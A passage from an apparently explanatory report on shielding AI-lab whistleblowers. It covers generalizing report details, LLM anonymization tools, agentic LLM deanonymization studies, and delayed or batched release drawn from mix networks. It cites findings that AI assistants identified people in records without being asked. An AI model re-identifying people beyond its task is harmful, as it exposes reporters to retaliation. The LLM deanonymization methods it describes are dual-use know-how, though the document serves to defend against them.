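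A more general wording also needs to increase the number of people who could have made the report. Changing the score to "exceeded the limit" does this, because all forty recipients of the summary knew that much. Changing it further, to "did badly", would make the report vaguer without adding any suspects.

The remark is harder to generalize. Even a vague version, "Managers discussed the result", points to the six people in the room, because only they knew about the discussion. "Managers had the result before the launch" works better, because all forty people who received the summary could see who else had received it. The editor has replaced the remark with a different fact that supports nearly the same accusation.

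The estimates should err on the low side. If forty people received the email but server records show that only fourteen opened it, the employer has fourteen suspects. No number is safe, however. *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) points out that an employer could retaliate by firing a whole department of five.

The reporter checks the final text for details that could identify her. She may know that half of the forty people were on leave that week, or that she used the phrase "exceeded the limit" when she complained to her manager.

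### The same report at three levels of detail

The draft is the detailed version. After the six steps, the intermediate version reads:

> Heron exceeded the company's own limit in an evaluation of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Managers had the result before the launch, and the company released the model anyway.

An editor who was still worried could produce a general version:

> In the past year, the company released a model that had failed one of its own safety evaluations.

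Suppose that two other models released that year had also failed an evaluation, and that 120 people saw at least one of the three results.

| | Detailed | Intermediate | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who fit | 2 | 40 | 120 |
| Bits of uncertainty left | 1.0 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Each person's chance of being the author | 50% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| What a recipient could verify | The score, the launch decision and, from other people at the meeting, the remark | The failed evaluation, and that managers had the result | That some model failed, after searching a year of records |
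| What it could fix | Heron's safeguards and the way managers approve launches | The same, with less evidence about the managers | At most, the way managers approve launches |
| What it could compare with other reports | The type and size of the danger, and the reason for ignoring it | The type of danger, and that managers had the result | The number of models released after failing a test |

Moving from the detailed to the intermediate version multiplies the number of people who could have written the report by 20 and keeps most of the report's value. Moving from the intermediate to the general version only triples that number, and it removes the information engineers need to fix anything. An employer is unlikely to need the general version to start an inquiry, so an editor has little reason to send it when the intermediate one is available.

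Whether the general version protects the reporter also depends on luck. If Heron was the only model to fail an evaluation that year, the same forty people could have made the report, and the editor has removed most of its usefulness without making the reporter harder to identify.

All these figures assume that none of the suspects had already objected to the launch.

### A rewriting tool for whistleblowers

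Staufer, Pallas and Berendt built a prototype that helps whistleblowers edit their own reports. They give the example of an invented employee, Jane Doe, who works in a group of five and sees her manager pour a toxic resin into a sink. If she names the manager, the date and the room, the company could suspect anyone in her group and possibly others who use the room. If she leaves out his name but writes that it happened after "our group meeting", she is one of five suspects, and if only she stayed behind after the meeting, the company can identify her. A report that names the culprit can therefore expose its author less than one that doesn't, and software that only removes names would not account for this.

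The tool sorts words into three levels of concern. By default, exact dates and the names of people, places and organizations are highly concerning, misspelled or surprising words are of medium concern, and ordinary nouns and adjectives are only potentially concerning. The user can change any of these labels based on her knowledge of her workplace, which the software lacks. The tool then replaces some words with broader ones ("car" becomes "vehicle") and deletes others or swaps them for phrases like "certain person". Finally, a language model paraphrases the remaining text in a neutral style.

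To test how well this hides an author's style, Staufer and colleagues ran the tool on film reviews by 62 people. Software identified the right author 98.81% of the time before the rewriting and 31.22% after, which is still well above the 1.6% expected from random guessing. They also report that the tool preserved up to 73.1% of the meaning, but this figure comes from a smaller model with different settings, so a user can't expect both results at once. The figure is also a similarity score between two texts, which is a rough guide to whether a reader could still act on a report.

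A second test used 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The tool hid 93% of the indirect identifiers but only 53% of the direct ones, partly because the language model put names back with slightly different spellings. About 43% of the rewritten cases also contained invented article numbers, and a fifth contained invented dates. In a safety report, an invented date could be worse than a missing one, because the employer could check it and truthfully say that nothing happened that day.

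The researchers also tried the tool on the testimony of a whistleblower in the Hunter Biden tax case. It changed "DOJ Tax", the office that had decided against charges, to "proper noun", so readers could no longer tell who had made the decision. "Gray hairs" became "grey body covering". Anyone using such a tool has to check its output carefully. Staufer and colleagues agree, and say they have not yet tested it with real users. The tool's best idea, letting the whistleblower set the levels of concern, also remains largely untested, because the tests on film reviews used only the default labels.

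### Replacing words with broader true ones

*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of invented facts with a method called INTACT. For each risky phrase, a language model suggests five replacements, from the most specific to the most general. For "Catholic", the list starts with "Christian" and ends with "Believer in a particular faith". The model then reads the edited document and makes five guesses at the original phrase. INTACT keeps the most specific replacement that stops the model from guessing the original, which in this example is "Monotheist". If the model can guess the original whichever replacement is used, INTACT substitutes a label such as "organization".

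The researchers applied INTACT to 1,268 documents from the same human rights court. A human rater judged 93% of a sample of its replacements truthful, compared with 20% for a common tool that substitutes made-up details. INTACT's replacements raised the risk of re-identification by less than one percentage point compared with deleting the phrases. On a smaller set of 127 cases, the difference was 1.6 points.

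INTACT also did well on a task that resembles looking for patterns across safety reports. The researchers used software to group the 127 cases by similarity, before and after editing. On a scale where 100% means identical groupings, INTACT scored 80% and deletion scored 30%. An intake body that wants to notice when several developers have the same problem should therefore make details more general rather than black them out.

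Two of INTACT's limitations matter for safety reports. Human readers had already marked the risky phrases in the court documents, so INTACT did not have to find them. And its test measures whether a model can guess the missing words, whereas a reporter needs to know whether the employer can guess the author. A model might be unable to identify the meeting described as "an internal discussion", but the head of product would remember it. Pilán and colleagues say that the method offers no guarantee in advance and that users should test the edited text.

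### Newer tools

In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) later tried to automate the counting by having language models estimate how many people in the world fit the facts in an online post. Their method estimates the share of people who fit each fact, among people who fit the related facts already counted, and multiplies the shares. This avoids treating related facts as independent, the error that produced 0.03 suspects in the Heron example. The method's estimates were within a factor of five of careful human estimates 73% of the time.

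However, the method relies on public statistics. A census can help a model estimate how many nurses live in a city, but not how many people at an AI developer opened a file. In *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026), Li, Yu and Hirschberg used a similar estimate as a goal when tuning software that rewrites questions to chatbots. The estimated number of matching people changed little for most models, and they had not checked their estimates against real populations. For now, someone making a report who has a list of meeting attendees can probably estimate better than a model how many people the report could have come from.

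Li, Wen and Li (2026) improved the rewriting in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, using 53 interviews whose speakers an AI agent had traced through web searches. Their system uses an agent to find the passages that give the speaker away, rewrites only those, and picks the least revealing of several attempts. With the strongest versions of the system, attackers could still identify 0 to 7 of the 53 speakers, compared with 26 to 40 after ordinary removal of names and similar details. The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the useful information, by the researchers' measure, while ordinary removal kept 96%.

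The same study shows the risk of pasting a draft into a chatbot and asking for an anonymous version. Attackers identified 11 to 18 speakers after a single rewrite with brief instructions. They identified 23 to 33 when the instructions were detailed, probably because those instructions also told the model what to preserve.

Pasting a draft into an outside service also reveals it to another company or, for some AI staff, their own employer. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) and *GRASP* (2026) describe small models that could avoid this by running on the user's own computer. Each model is trained to do every step itself: rewriting the text, attacking the anonymity of the rewrite, and judging how much of the meaning remains.

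### Writing style and knowledge

Paraphrasing a report can hide the writer's style but not what the writer knows. If the Heron report quotes the launch meeting, the same six people could be the source of the quotation no matter how often a model rewords it, as long as the meaning stays the same.

Style is still worth removing, because an employer can compare a report with years of its staff's emails and documents. Simple paraphrasing only partly hides it. In one test in *I Am No One* (2026), paraphrasing lowered a score for identifying authors from 66 to 53 out of 100. Software that first studied five samples of each author's writing, and then avoided their habits, lowered it to 26.

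Paraphrasing hides an author less well when the content points to them. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested 34 stories by writers whom Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar. The model named the right author for 32 of them, and for an average of 27.5 after another model had paraphrased the stories to disguise their style. Paraphrasing reduced correct identifications least for stories and academic papers, perhaps because it leaves plots and research topics intact. An AI researcher who reports a flaw in the area she publishes on may likewise be identifiable after her report is paraphrased.

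It makes sense to settle the facts before a language model paraphrases the report. Someone then has to compare the paraphrase with the approved text, since the model may have added a fact or restored a detail that the editor removed.

### Different versions for different readers

If a report is too general, the employer can safely ignore it. In the vaguest version of Jane Doe's report, somebody poured a liquid into something on some date in some room. Staufer and colleagues concede that neither the company nor a court would follow this up. The general version of the Heron report is almost as weak, because managers could reply that models often fail a test and that they handled each case properly.

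The objection is weaker against the intermediate version, because the board can see from it which evaluation to ask about. But managers might claim that Heron barely exceeded the limit, and the report no longer contains the score that would prove them wrong.

An intake body can avoid much of this problem by keeping the detailed version to itself. It checks that version, then sends the employer the intermediate one, adding that it has seen evidence that the result was well over the limit. If the public needs to know, it publishes the general version. Readers who trust the intake body then have a reason to take the report seriously without seeing the score. But the intake body needs to check whether the added statement, like any other fact, could help identify the reporter. If only the nine testers could have supplied that evidence, mentioning it narrows the employer's list of suspects from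 forty to nine.

Every fact in the public version should also be in the employer's version, because the employer will read both. Sweeney gives the example of two US government departments that declassified different parts of the same information, which let a reader with both releases reconstruct the original. An intake body could make the same mistake by telling the employer about the managers and a newspaper about the score.

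Checking the detailed version also puts the reporter at risk. If the intake body asks the company for the minutes of one launch meeting, managers will suspect the people who were there. Asking for the evaluation and launch records of every model released that year would be safer. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, also assume that an auditor sees the reports and the employer sees only whom the auditor inspects. They warn that an inspection alone can expose the reporter if few employees had the information.

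The approach works best when the complaint is about a model. Engineers can strengthen Heron's safeguards without knowing what anyone said at the meeting. It works much less well when the complaint is that the head of product lied there, because the employer can't investigate and the accused can't respond without learning roughly what the six people heard. If the intake body has the power to question all six, it can do that and keep the remark to itself. Otherwise the reporter has to choose between making the accusation and staying hidden among the forty.

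## Whether generalized reports withstand re-identification

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published interviews in which an AI interviewer asked 1,250 people how they used AI at work. The 125 scientists among them each described a recent research project, and Anthropic redacted some identifying details. The scientists' interviews are the closest published parallel to an AI safety report, because in both, a researcher explains specialized work without giving a name.

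Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the scientists. A language model first picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. A second model searched the web for publications that fit each description and rated its confidence in each match. Seven interviews had a match with the highest rating, and Li accepted six of these after checking them by hand. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

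A matching paper can have several authors, so it doesn't always single out the interviewee, but some of the six matches involved a thesis, which has only one. The clues included methods, timelines and team make-up. Some scientists were vague at first but gave identifying details when the interviewer asked follow-up questions. An intake body that questions a reporter will collect the same kind of detail, so it has to generalize the answers as carefully as the original report.

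Li notified Anthropic a day after the release. The company replied that the participants had agreed to publication, and that it had meant the redaction as a courtesy, not a privacy safeguard.

### Further attempts on the same interviews

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Its recall, the share of people it correctly identified, was therefore 27% (9 of 33), and its precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was 82% (9 of 11). If an employer did equally well, most reporters would not be identified, but about one accusation in five would be against the wrong person.

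Ko, Jeong and colleagues (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026) also confirmed six matches, but could not tell whether they were the same six as Li's. One scientist had described their research philosophy in nearly the same words as on a public profile.

Li's attack verifiably identified a person or a small group in only 53 of the 1,250 interviews, about 4%, and Li and colleagues tested their rewriting system on those 53 transcripts. Some of the others may become identifiable once a matching publication appears. In the seventh case, which Li did not count, the paper seemed to be still under review.

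Older tests were more reassuring. In *Textwash* (Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes, 2022), people trying to name the subjects of anonymized descriptions succeeded 1% to 2% of the time in realistic cases. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) found that language models could often identify people from anonymized Wikipedia pages but struggled with Swiss court rulings. The texts are too different to show a trend, but the Swiss result suggests that an attacker needs something to match the text against, since there is probably much less online about an ordinary litigant than about someone with a Wikipedia page.

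### What redaction leaves behind, and what differential privacy removes

In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues measured how much an attacker can learn from edited text. They used real conversations with ChatGPT and patient descriptions from medical exam questions. Their attacker knew three facts about a person, worded differently from the record. Software used them to find the most likely record in the edited collection, and a language model then judged how much of the original information that record still revealed.

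After Microsoft's commercial tool had removed personal information from the patient descriptions, 74% of the information was still available, compared with 85% for unedited descriptions, so the tool made little difference. It searches for explicit identifiers such as names and dates, and does not change the account of the illness. The attacker was given three true facts from the record, which may be more than a stranger would know but is realistic for an employer, who often knows more.

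The researchers also tried differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output would look almost the same if any one person's record were missing. Lower values of a parameter called ε make the guarantee stricter. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, to write synthetic patient descriptions. Without the guarantee, an attacker could recover 48% of the original information. Even a very loose guarantee, with ε at 1,024, reduced this to 10%.

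But the descriptions no longer helped a model answer the exam questions. It got 42% right with them, 44% with no description at all, and 61% with synthetic descriptions generated without the guarantee. One description generated with ε at 3 contradicted itself, reporting a physical examination that found nothing abnormal and then tenderness in the patient's back and limbs and a growth in his abdomen.

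Li and colleagues found the same problem with a method that replaces words one at a time. At the strictest setting, attackers identified none of the 53 interviewees, but the method kept none of the useful information. At the loosest setting, it kept 59% of that information, but attackers identified 4 to 10 people, depending on the attacker.

Better models than GPT-2 would write more coherent text but would not solve the main problem for safety reports. If only one employee has warned that Heron, an invented model, exceeded its limit, a release that would look the same without her report cannot contain her warning. Differential privacy is better suited to counting what hundreds of people reported.

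### Crowds and short lists

Lermen and colleagues also tested how much a shorter list of candidates helps. They removed names and links from accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, then started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find the same people's accounts. Language models summarized each account, searched for similar ones, compared the best candidates and rated the confidence of their matches. At 99% precision, the method found 45% of the people, while an older statistical method found 0.1%.

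At 90% precision, recall was 55% with 89,000 accounts to choose from, 68% with 1,000, 82% with 100 and 90% with 10. The researchers fitted a line to these results, where *N* is the number of candidates:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 log₁₀ *N*

The line gives 69% for a company of 2,000 and 84% for the forty people who knew that Heron had exceeded its limit. A one-page report would give an attacker far less information than these accounts did, since the accounts could hold years of posts. Their owners may also have been careless about privacy, because they had publicly linked the accounts to their real names. In another experiment, the researchers matched people's comments about films in different forums. They identified 3% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. So cutting details from a report may protect its author at least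 as much as adding suspects does.

Forty colleagues should also be harder to tell apart than forty strangers, because they are more alike. It is unclear how much harder, because *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) found that models could identify who wrote an anonymized paper from among closely related experts, which human reviewers could not reliably do.

A list can also help by prompting a guess. In one check in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026), a model had to infer a fact about a patient without a list of options. It gave an answer for only a quarter of the unedited texts and fewer than a tenth of the edited ones. A text that looks safe in such a test may not be safe from someone who has a list.

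### What an employer has and lacks

The employer starts with a short list of possible reporters, and it also has access records, calendars and internal documents. But AI developers don't publish much of their staff's work, so the employer may have less public text to match. It may therefore be unable to identify a reporter by matching a description to a published paper, which is how the interviewed scientists were exposed.

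No published study appears to have tested whether an observer with real access logs and internal messages could identify the author of a generalized safety report. Charpentier and Lison (2025) came closest in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*. They used court rulings and synthetic clinical notes with names, places and other identifiers removed. They gave an attacker a list of everyone the documents might be about and varied which other documents the attacker could search. The table shows how often the right name was among the attacker's ten best guesses.

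| What the attacker could search | Court rulings (127 candidates) | Clinical notes (85 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| Related background documents | 31.5% | 62.1% |
| Also the originals of all the other documents | 29.1% | 77.9% |
| Also the original of this document | 61.4% | 98.7% |

Ten random guesses would include the right name 8% of the time for the rulings and 12% for the notes. An employer investigating a report usually has documents that contain the same facts, but not the reporter's own draft, so its chances of identifying the reporter fall somewhere in the middle of the table. If the reporter wrote the draft on a company laptop, the employer can get the draft too, and the bottom row applies.

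These percentages don't transfer directly to safety reports. The attacker used fairly small models, the editors had blanked out details instead of broadening them, and the attacker was looking for the person a document was about, who is seldom the author of a safety report. The jump in the last row should still carry over, because finding a matching original takes little skill. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker who searches the originals for phrases from the edited text. If the Heron report borrows a phrase from the summary that forty people received, this search leads back to those forty people, and if it borrows one from the author's own memo, the search leads to her.

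Ko and colleagues tested whether AI models could match people across tables, some of which resembled access records. They invented pairs of tables, each listing ten people, with exactly one person in both. Some tables included details such as when people started work and when they entered restricted areas. With tables of this kind, GPT-5 found the shared person in 90% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 85%.

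The models also identified people without being asked. Given only an ordinary question about the same data, GPT-5 identified the person in 25% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 70%. A manager who asks an AI assistant to check a safety complaint against company records might therefore learn who made it, even if the manager only wanted to fix the problem. Averaged over all the kinds of data, an instruction to protect privacy cut Claude 4.5's rate of unrequested identifications from 77% to 7%, while its score for completing the task fell from 0.97 to 0.92. An employer that has promised not to look for the people who made reports could give its own AI systems such an instruction.

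Filing more than one report is a further risk. When Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 redacted ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people, it correctly named one member by combining hints about workplace, research topic and career dates across the conversations. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) warns that several rewritten texts by one author can reveal a style that one text would not. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) reports that attributing a text by its style becomes highly reliable at around 10,000 words and is less certain for shorter passages. Most safety reports are much shorter than that.

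The intermediate version of the Heron report should hold up well against a model that has only the text and the forty names, since every fact in it fits all forty people. Most of the remaining danger comes from the employer's records, which the editor can't change.

An employer can also trust its list too much. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision when the right person may not be on the list:

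precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the probability that the author is on the list. If she is, the attacker names her with probability *T* and someone else with probability *W*. If she isn't, it names somebody with probability *F*. With *T* at 50%, *W* at 5% and *F* at 10%, 91% of accusations are correct if the author is certainly on the list. The figure drops to 77% if there is an even chance that the author is someone who isn't on it, such as a colleague who heard about the result over lunch.

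### Attacking a draft before sending it

An editor can use the same models to find the details that give an author away. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online comment about "this left shark thing", which the writer had walked over to see after final exams. The comment names no place, so software that searches for place names would miss the clue. But "left shark" was a nickname for a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so a reader can work out that the writer lived there.

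Their method works in rounds:

1. One model reads the text and tries to infer facts about the author, such as age, occupation and location, giving its reasons.
2. A second model uses those reasons to remove or broaden the words that gave the facts away.
3. The first model attacks the new version. The rounds continue until it can infer nothing more or reaches a fixed limit.

The researchers tested this on comments by 426 Reddit users. An attacker using GPT-4 inferred 87% of the personal facts correctly from the original comments, 66% after Microsoft's tool had edited them, 45% after three rounds of the new method and 42% after five. Five rounds of GPT-4 editing without the method's attacks protected the users less than two rounds with them.

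The table shows how privacy and meaning changed with each round. The ratings of meaning come from a separate test in which 50 people compared invented comments with their edited versions.

| Editing method | Attacker infers the city | Attacker infers the country | Meaning preserved (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 24.6% | 59.2% | 0.47 |
| One round | 6.8% | 61.8% | 0.79 |
| Two rounds | 4.1% | 46.1% | 0.73 |
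| Three rounds | 1.3% | 46.1% | 0.67 |

The attacker almost lost the ability to infer the city but could still often infer the country. That is roughly the right result for a safety report, because broad facts fit many people and are often what the recipient needs. The first round produced most of the reduction in city inferences, while each later round removed more meaning for a smaller gain in privacy.

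Other researchers have found this method useful but incomplete. In tests by Xin and colleagues, an attacker could still match 54% of the patient descriptions to the right person after three rounds. It could match 39% if it knew the opening facts of a description, often the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and 64% if it knew the closing ones, such as laboratory results. The method had looked for eight types of personal fact, which did not include laboratory results or attendance at a launch meeting.

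Li and colleagues dealt with this by first having an agent search the web for other details in each interview that could identify the speaker, and adding them to the list. With the original eight types, three different attackers identified 8, 14 and 10 of the 53 interviewees. With the longer list, they identified 4, 6 and 0. The share of useful information that survived barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.0%. It probably helped that the system could remove much of a scientist's background without touching their views on AI. A safety report has fewer identifying details that can be removed without losing useful information, since the Heron test score both identifies the nine testers and shows how bad the result was.

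For a safety report, the editor could replace the web search with a list of who knew what. The attacking model would get the draft, the list and a description of what the employer probably remembers, then rank the suspects and explain its ranking. Given the detailed Heron draft, it should pick the two testers who attended the launch meeting and cite the score and the remark as its reasons. The editor would generalize those passages and run the attack again. It makes sense to stop when the model can't rank anyone above the rest, or when the next change would remove something the recipient needs.

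A person still has to choose the new wording. A model working from the draft alone could not have replaced the remark with "Managers had the result before the launch", because the draft didn't contain that fact.

A failed attack is also weak evidence that a rewritten report is safe. In the test with the longer list, Google's Gemini 3 Flash identified nobody from the rewritten interviews, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini identified six people from the same interviews. An editor should therefore try several models and assume that the employer may have a better one. Staab and colleagues caution that their method does not guarantee protection against an attacker with more background knowledge.

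### Keeping the draft out of the employer's logs

If an employee runs such an attack in her employer's own chatbot, the company's logs could contain the original report, every later version, the list of suspects and the time of writing. Generalizing the report won't protect her if the company has those records.

Hiding the account name may not be enough to keep a report anonymous. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examined whether a provider could recognize the author of an anonymous prompt from earlier conversations it could already link to particular users. Rewriting the prompts to disguise their authors had a negligible effect on the provider's success. An employee who has used the company's chatbot for months has left plenty of writing to compare with a report.

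A model running on the reporter's own computer avoids this, and the loss of quality may be small. Staab and colleagues found that the freely downloadable Llama 3.1 70B came close to GPT-4. In the interview tests, two smaller Qwen models protected speakers about as well as GPT-4.1 and preserved slightly more of the useful information.

The Qwen tests were not fully private, however. The researchers ran the models through an online service, after a different model with web search had read each original interview to find the identifying details. A reporter who copied the whole procedure would expose her draft at that first step, but she can list the identifying details by hand instead. She also needs to use her own computer, because an employer may monitor a work laptop even when the model on it runs offline.

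## Delaying reports and releasing them in batches

A report's release date is also a clue to its author, even when the wording is general. An intake body can weaken that clue by delaying release, since a delay can hide which event prompted the report and when the author sent it.

### What the date gives away

On a Tuesday, six people at the invented developer hear managers decide to release Heron despite its failed evaluation. On Wednesday, a newspaper prints an anonymous complaint that the company ignores its own safety tests. The managers will suspect those six first, even though the complaint doesn't mention the meeting and any of the 2,000 staff could have written it. If the same complaint appears three months later instead, other meetings, launches or arguments since then could have prompted it.

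Delay can also increase the number of people who know a fact. If the six talk to colleagues, 60 people might have heard what the head of product said after three months. A report that includes the remark would then have 60 possible authors, up from six, a gain of 3.3 bits. The real gain is probably smaller, since someone who heard the remark secondhand is less likely to report it or to quote it correctly. The gain also depends on people talking. If the nine testers keep Heron's exact score to themselves, a report that includes it will still have only nine possible authors after a year.

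The editor has to remove anything that shows when a report was written. For example, a report that uses a code name the company dropped in April was probably written before then.

The time a report is sent can help identify its sender, because employers and network operators have records of who was online and when. *Seeking Anonymity in an Internet Panopticon* (Feigenbaum and Ford, 2013) describes a Harvard student who made a bomb threat through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. The FBI caught him by, in effect, checking who was using both Tor and Harvard's network at the time. An employer can make a similar comparison if an intake body publishes a safety report an hour after receiving it. Publishing at some point within three months leaves the employer with three months of records to search. The wait has to vary, because an employer that knows the intake body always waits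 30 days can count back from the publication date to find when the report was sent.

It is usually better for the intake body to hold a report than for the reporter to delay making it. The intake body can then ask questions while the reporter still remembers the answers and has access to the facts. A reporter who waits may also lose a reward. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's note to companies, points out that the US Justice Department rewards people only for reporting misconduct it doesn't already know about.

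### Batches in anonymous mail

The idea of releasing messages in batches comes from *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (Chaum, 1981), which proposed a computer, called a mix, that relays encrypted messages between people. The mix collects messages of equal size, removes a layer of encryption from each to change its appearance, and sends out the whole batch in alphabetical order. Someone who watches every message enter and leave still can't match the incoming messages to the outgoing ones.

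Chaum noticed that repeated messages would defeat this protection. If the same message goes in twice and comes out twice, an observer can match the input to the output. A staff member makes a similar mistake if she gives the same text to an intake body and to a journalist who prints it the next day.

A mix needs a rule for when to send a batch, and Serjantov, Dingledine and Syverson compared several in *From a Trickle to a Flood* (2002). A timed mix sends whatever it has at regular intervals. A threshold mix waits for a set number of messages. A mix can also combine these rules, sending at the end of a period only if enough messages have arrived. A pool mix holds back a few messages, chosen at random, each time it sends the rest.

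The table applies these rules to an intake body that receives 12 reports a year at random times.

| Rule | Fewest reports released together | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed: every quarter | 1 | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| Threshold: whenever five reports are waiting | 5 | 2 months | No limit |
| Both: at the end of a quarter, if at least five are waiting | 5 | 2.9 months | No limit |
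| Pool: whenever eight are waiting, release five and keep three | 5 | 5 months | No limit |

The timed rule releases reports on a set date even if there is only one, while the threshold rule holds them until enough have arrived, however long that takes. Serjantov and colleagues recommend a threshold for a spy in a hostile country, because one exposed message could ruin the spy, and a timer where speed is crucial and anonymity is a bonus. Releasing reports at the end of the quarter or when the fifth arrives, whichever comes first, has the weaknesses of both rules, because a report can still come out alone and a batch never exceeds five.

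The pool gives more anonymity than a plain batch of five would. Any report in today's batch could have arrived last month or last year, so an observer has to consider every earlier arrival. By Serjantov and colleagues' formula for pool mixes, the uncertainty can reach 3.8 bits, an effective size of about 14. But the average wait rises from two months to five, and a report could occasionally stay in the pool for over a year.

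Chaum suggested that people could also send dummy messages to fill out a batch. An intake body can't do this because publishing invented safety reports would destroy its credibility. The closest honest alternative is to hold back some real reports.

A reporter whose account doesn't appear in the next batch won't know whether the intake body is still holding it or has suppressed it. Serjantov and colleagues saw the same problem in mail. The freedom to delay messages, which helps an honest mix protect them, also helps a dishonest mix manipulate them. Chaum's mix could give each sender a signed receipt, which the sender could later use to prove that a message was missing from a batch. A receipt and a latest release date would let a reporter prove the same about a safety report, although a fixed date means that the report may have to be released alone.

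### An employer that fills the batch

In a flooding attack, an observer traces a message through a mix by surrounding it with junk messages. Suppose a threshold mix sends out messages in batches of 100. The observer intercepts the target message, sends in junk until the mix empties, and then lets the target in with 99 more junk messages. When the batch comes out, the observer recognizes its own 99, so the remaining message is the target. An observer can also isolate a message in a timed mix by blocking everyone else's messages for one period.

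An employer can't normally stop other people's reports from reaching an intake body, but it can send fake ones. If the intake body publishes whenever it has five reports and the employer has sent four fakes, the next genuine report will trigger publication almost as soon as it arrives. The employer then knows which report is genuine and roughly when the author sent it, and can check its network and building records for that week.

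A pool makes flooding harder. In one of Serjantov and colleagues' examples, a mix sends 100 messages at a time and keeps 60, and an attacker must send about 500 messages before they can expect fewer than one genuine message to remain. For the small intake body in the table, the same calculation gives only ten fake reports, which one person could write in an afternoon.

A better defence is to count only reports from verified employees. Checking senders' identities would defeat the purpose of anonymous mail, as the three researchers note, but an intake body that takes confidential reports already knows who its reporters are. An employer could still ask loyal staff to submit true but trivial complaints, which is a reason not to publish the number of reports that triggers a release.

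Serjantov and colleagues note that when traffic is low, a message can end up alone in a timed batch without any attack. Low traffic is normal for AI safety reports, so an employer may not need to attack the system to isolate a report.

### The arithmetic of rare reports

If other reports arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year, and the intake body publishes every *T* years, then the probability that a given report has no company is

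P(alone) = e^(−*λT*)

If staff file 12 other reports a year, a monthly batch contains an average of one other report, and the probability that a report is released alone is e⁻¹, or 37%. A quarterly batch contains an average of three others, which lowers the probability to 5%.

A batch can contain other reports but still too few to protect the person who made one. A quarterly batch has only a 35% chance of containing at least four other reports. If an intake body has no other reports on hand and waits for four more before releasing the batch, it will wait four months on average, and more than six months 15% of the time.

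Twelve reports a year may be a high estimate for one company. Of the 16 anonymous disclosures that AIWI counted in a year, six concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI. All 16 went through journalists, so an intake body might receive more or fewer.

| Other reports a year | Alone in a monthly batch | Alone in a quarterly batch | Alone in a six-month batch | Average wait for four more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
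| 12 | 37% | 5% | 0.2% | 4 months |
| 6 | 61% | 22% | 5% | 8 months |
| 1 | 92% | 78% | 61% | 4 years |

The formula also assumes that reports arrive independently, but a scandal or a bad launch probably prompts several at once, followed by months with very few. A report made during the rush then shares its batch with more reports than the table shows, and one made in the quiet months shares its batch with fewer.

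The last row may be the most realistic, because the other reports in a batch need to resemble the one they are meant to hide. Chaum's batches work because nobody can read the messages in them, whereas the employer can read every report that an intake body sends it. A batch might contain the Heron report and four others, about a broken fire door, unpaid overtime, a leak of customer data and a rival's chatbot. The employer could pick out the Heron report and would have the same forty suspects as if that report had come out alone.

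Even similar reports do not add to those forty, but they can obscure who sent which report. Suppose the employer knows that one of the forty called the intake body in May. If July's batch contains five complaints about the company's safety testing, she could have sent any of them. But if it contains only the Heron report and four about fire doors and overtime, the employer will have little doubt that the Heron report is hers.

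Generalizing reports can make them more alike, but the board would learn much less from five complaints that the company tests its models badly than from one that names Heron. An intake body that receives few reports about each company will therefore probably protect reporters more through the delay itself than through batching.

### Several reports from one person

*Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks* (Wolinsky, Syta and Ford, 2013) describes a blogger, Alice, who writes under a false name about corrupt officials in her city. A friend of one of the officials works for the local internet provider. The friend notes when each post appeared and looks up which customers were online at those times. Thousands were online for any one post, but after enough posts, Alice is the only customer who was online for all of them.

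A series of safety reports can expose its author in the same way, through what she knew as well as when she wrote. Suppose an employee who received the Heron summary sends several reports, each containing a new fact that half of the 39 other recipients also knew, and that knowing one fact doesn't make anyone more likely to know another. After one report, about 20 of the others are still suspects. After three, about five are, and after six she is probably the only suspect left. The employer can narrow the list this way only if it can tell that the reports have one author, but a phrase such as "as I warned in March" is enough to show that.

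A gap in reports can also help identify the reporter. Wolinsky and colleagues consider a case with two suspects, A and B, in which the reporter has nothing to report in half of all months. No report appears for three months, and B was away for all three. If B is the reporter, the gap is expected. If A is the reporter, the gap required three uneventful months in a row, which has a probability of one in eight. If A and B were equally likely at the start, the probability that B is the reporter is now eight in nine.

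In Wolinsky and colleagues' system, the remedy is to post less often. If Alice's posts appear at most once a day, everyone who goes online that day remains a suspect. For a safety report, it makes sense for the reporter to send follow-ups to the intake body as they come up, and for the intake body to publish one combined account. That account should contain no more facts than the reporter could safely have put in a single report.

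### What can happen to the model during the wait

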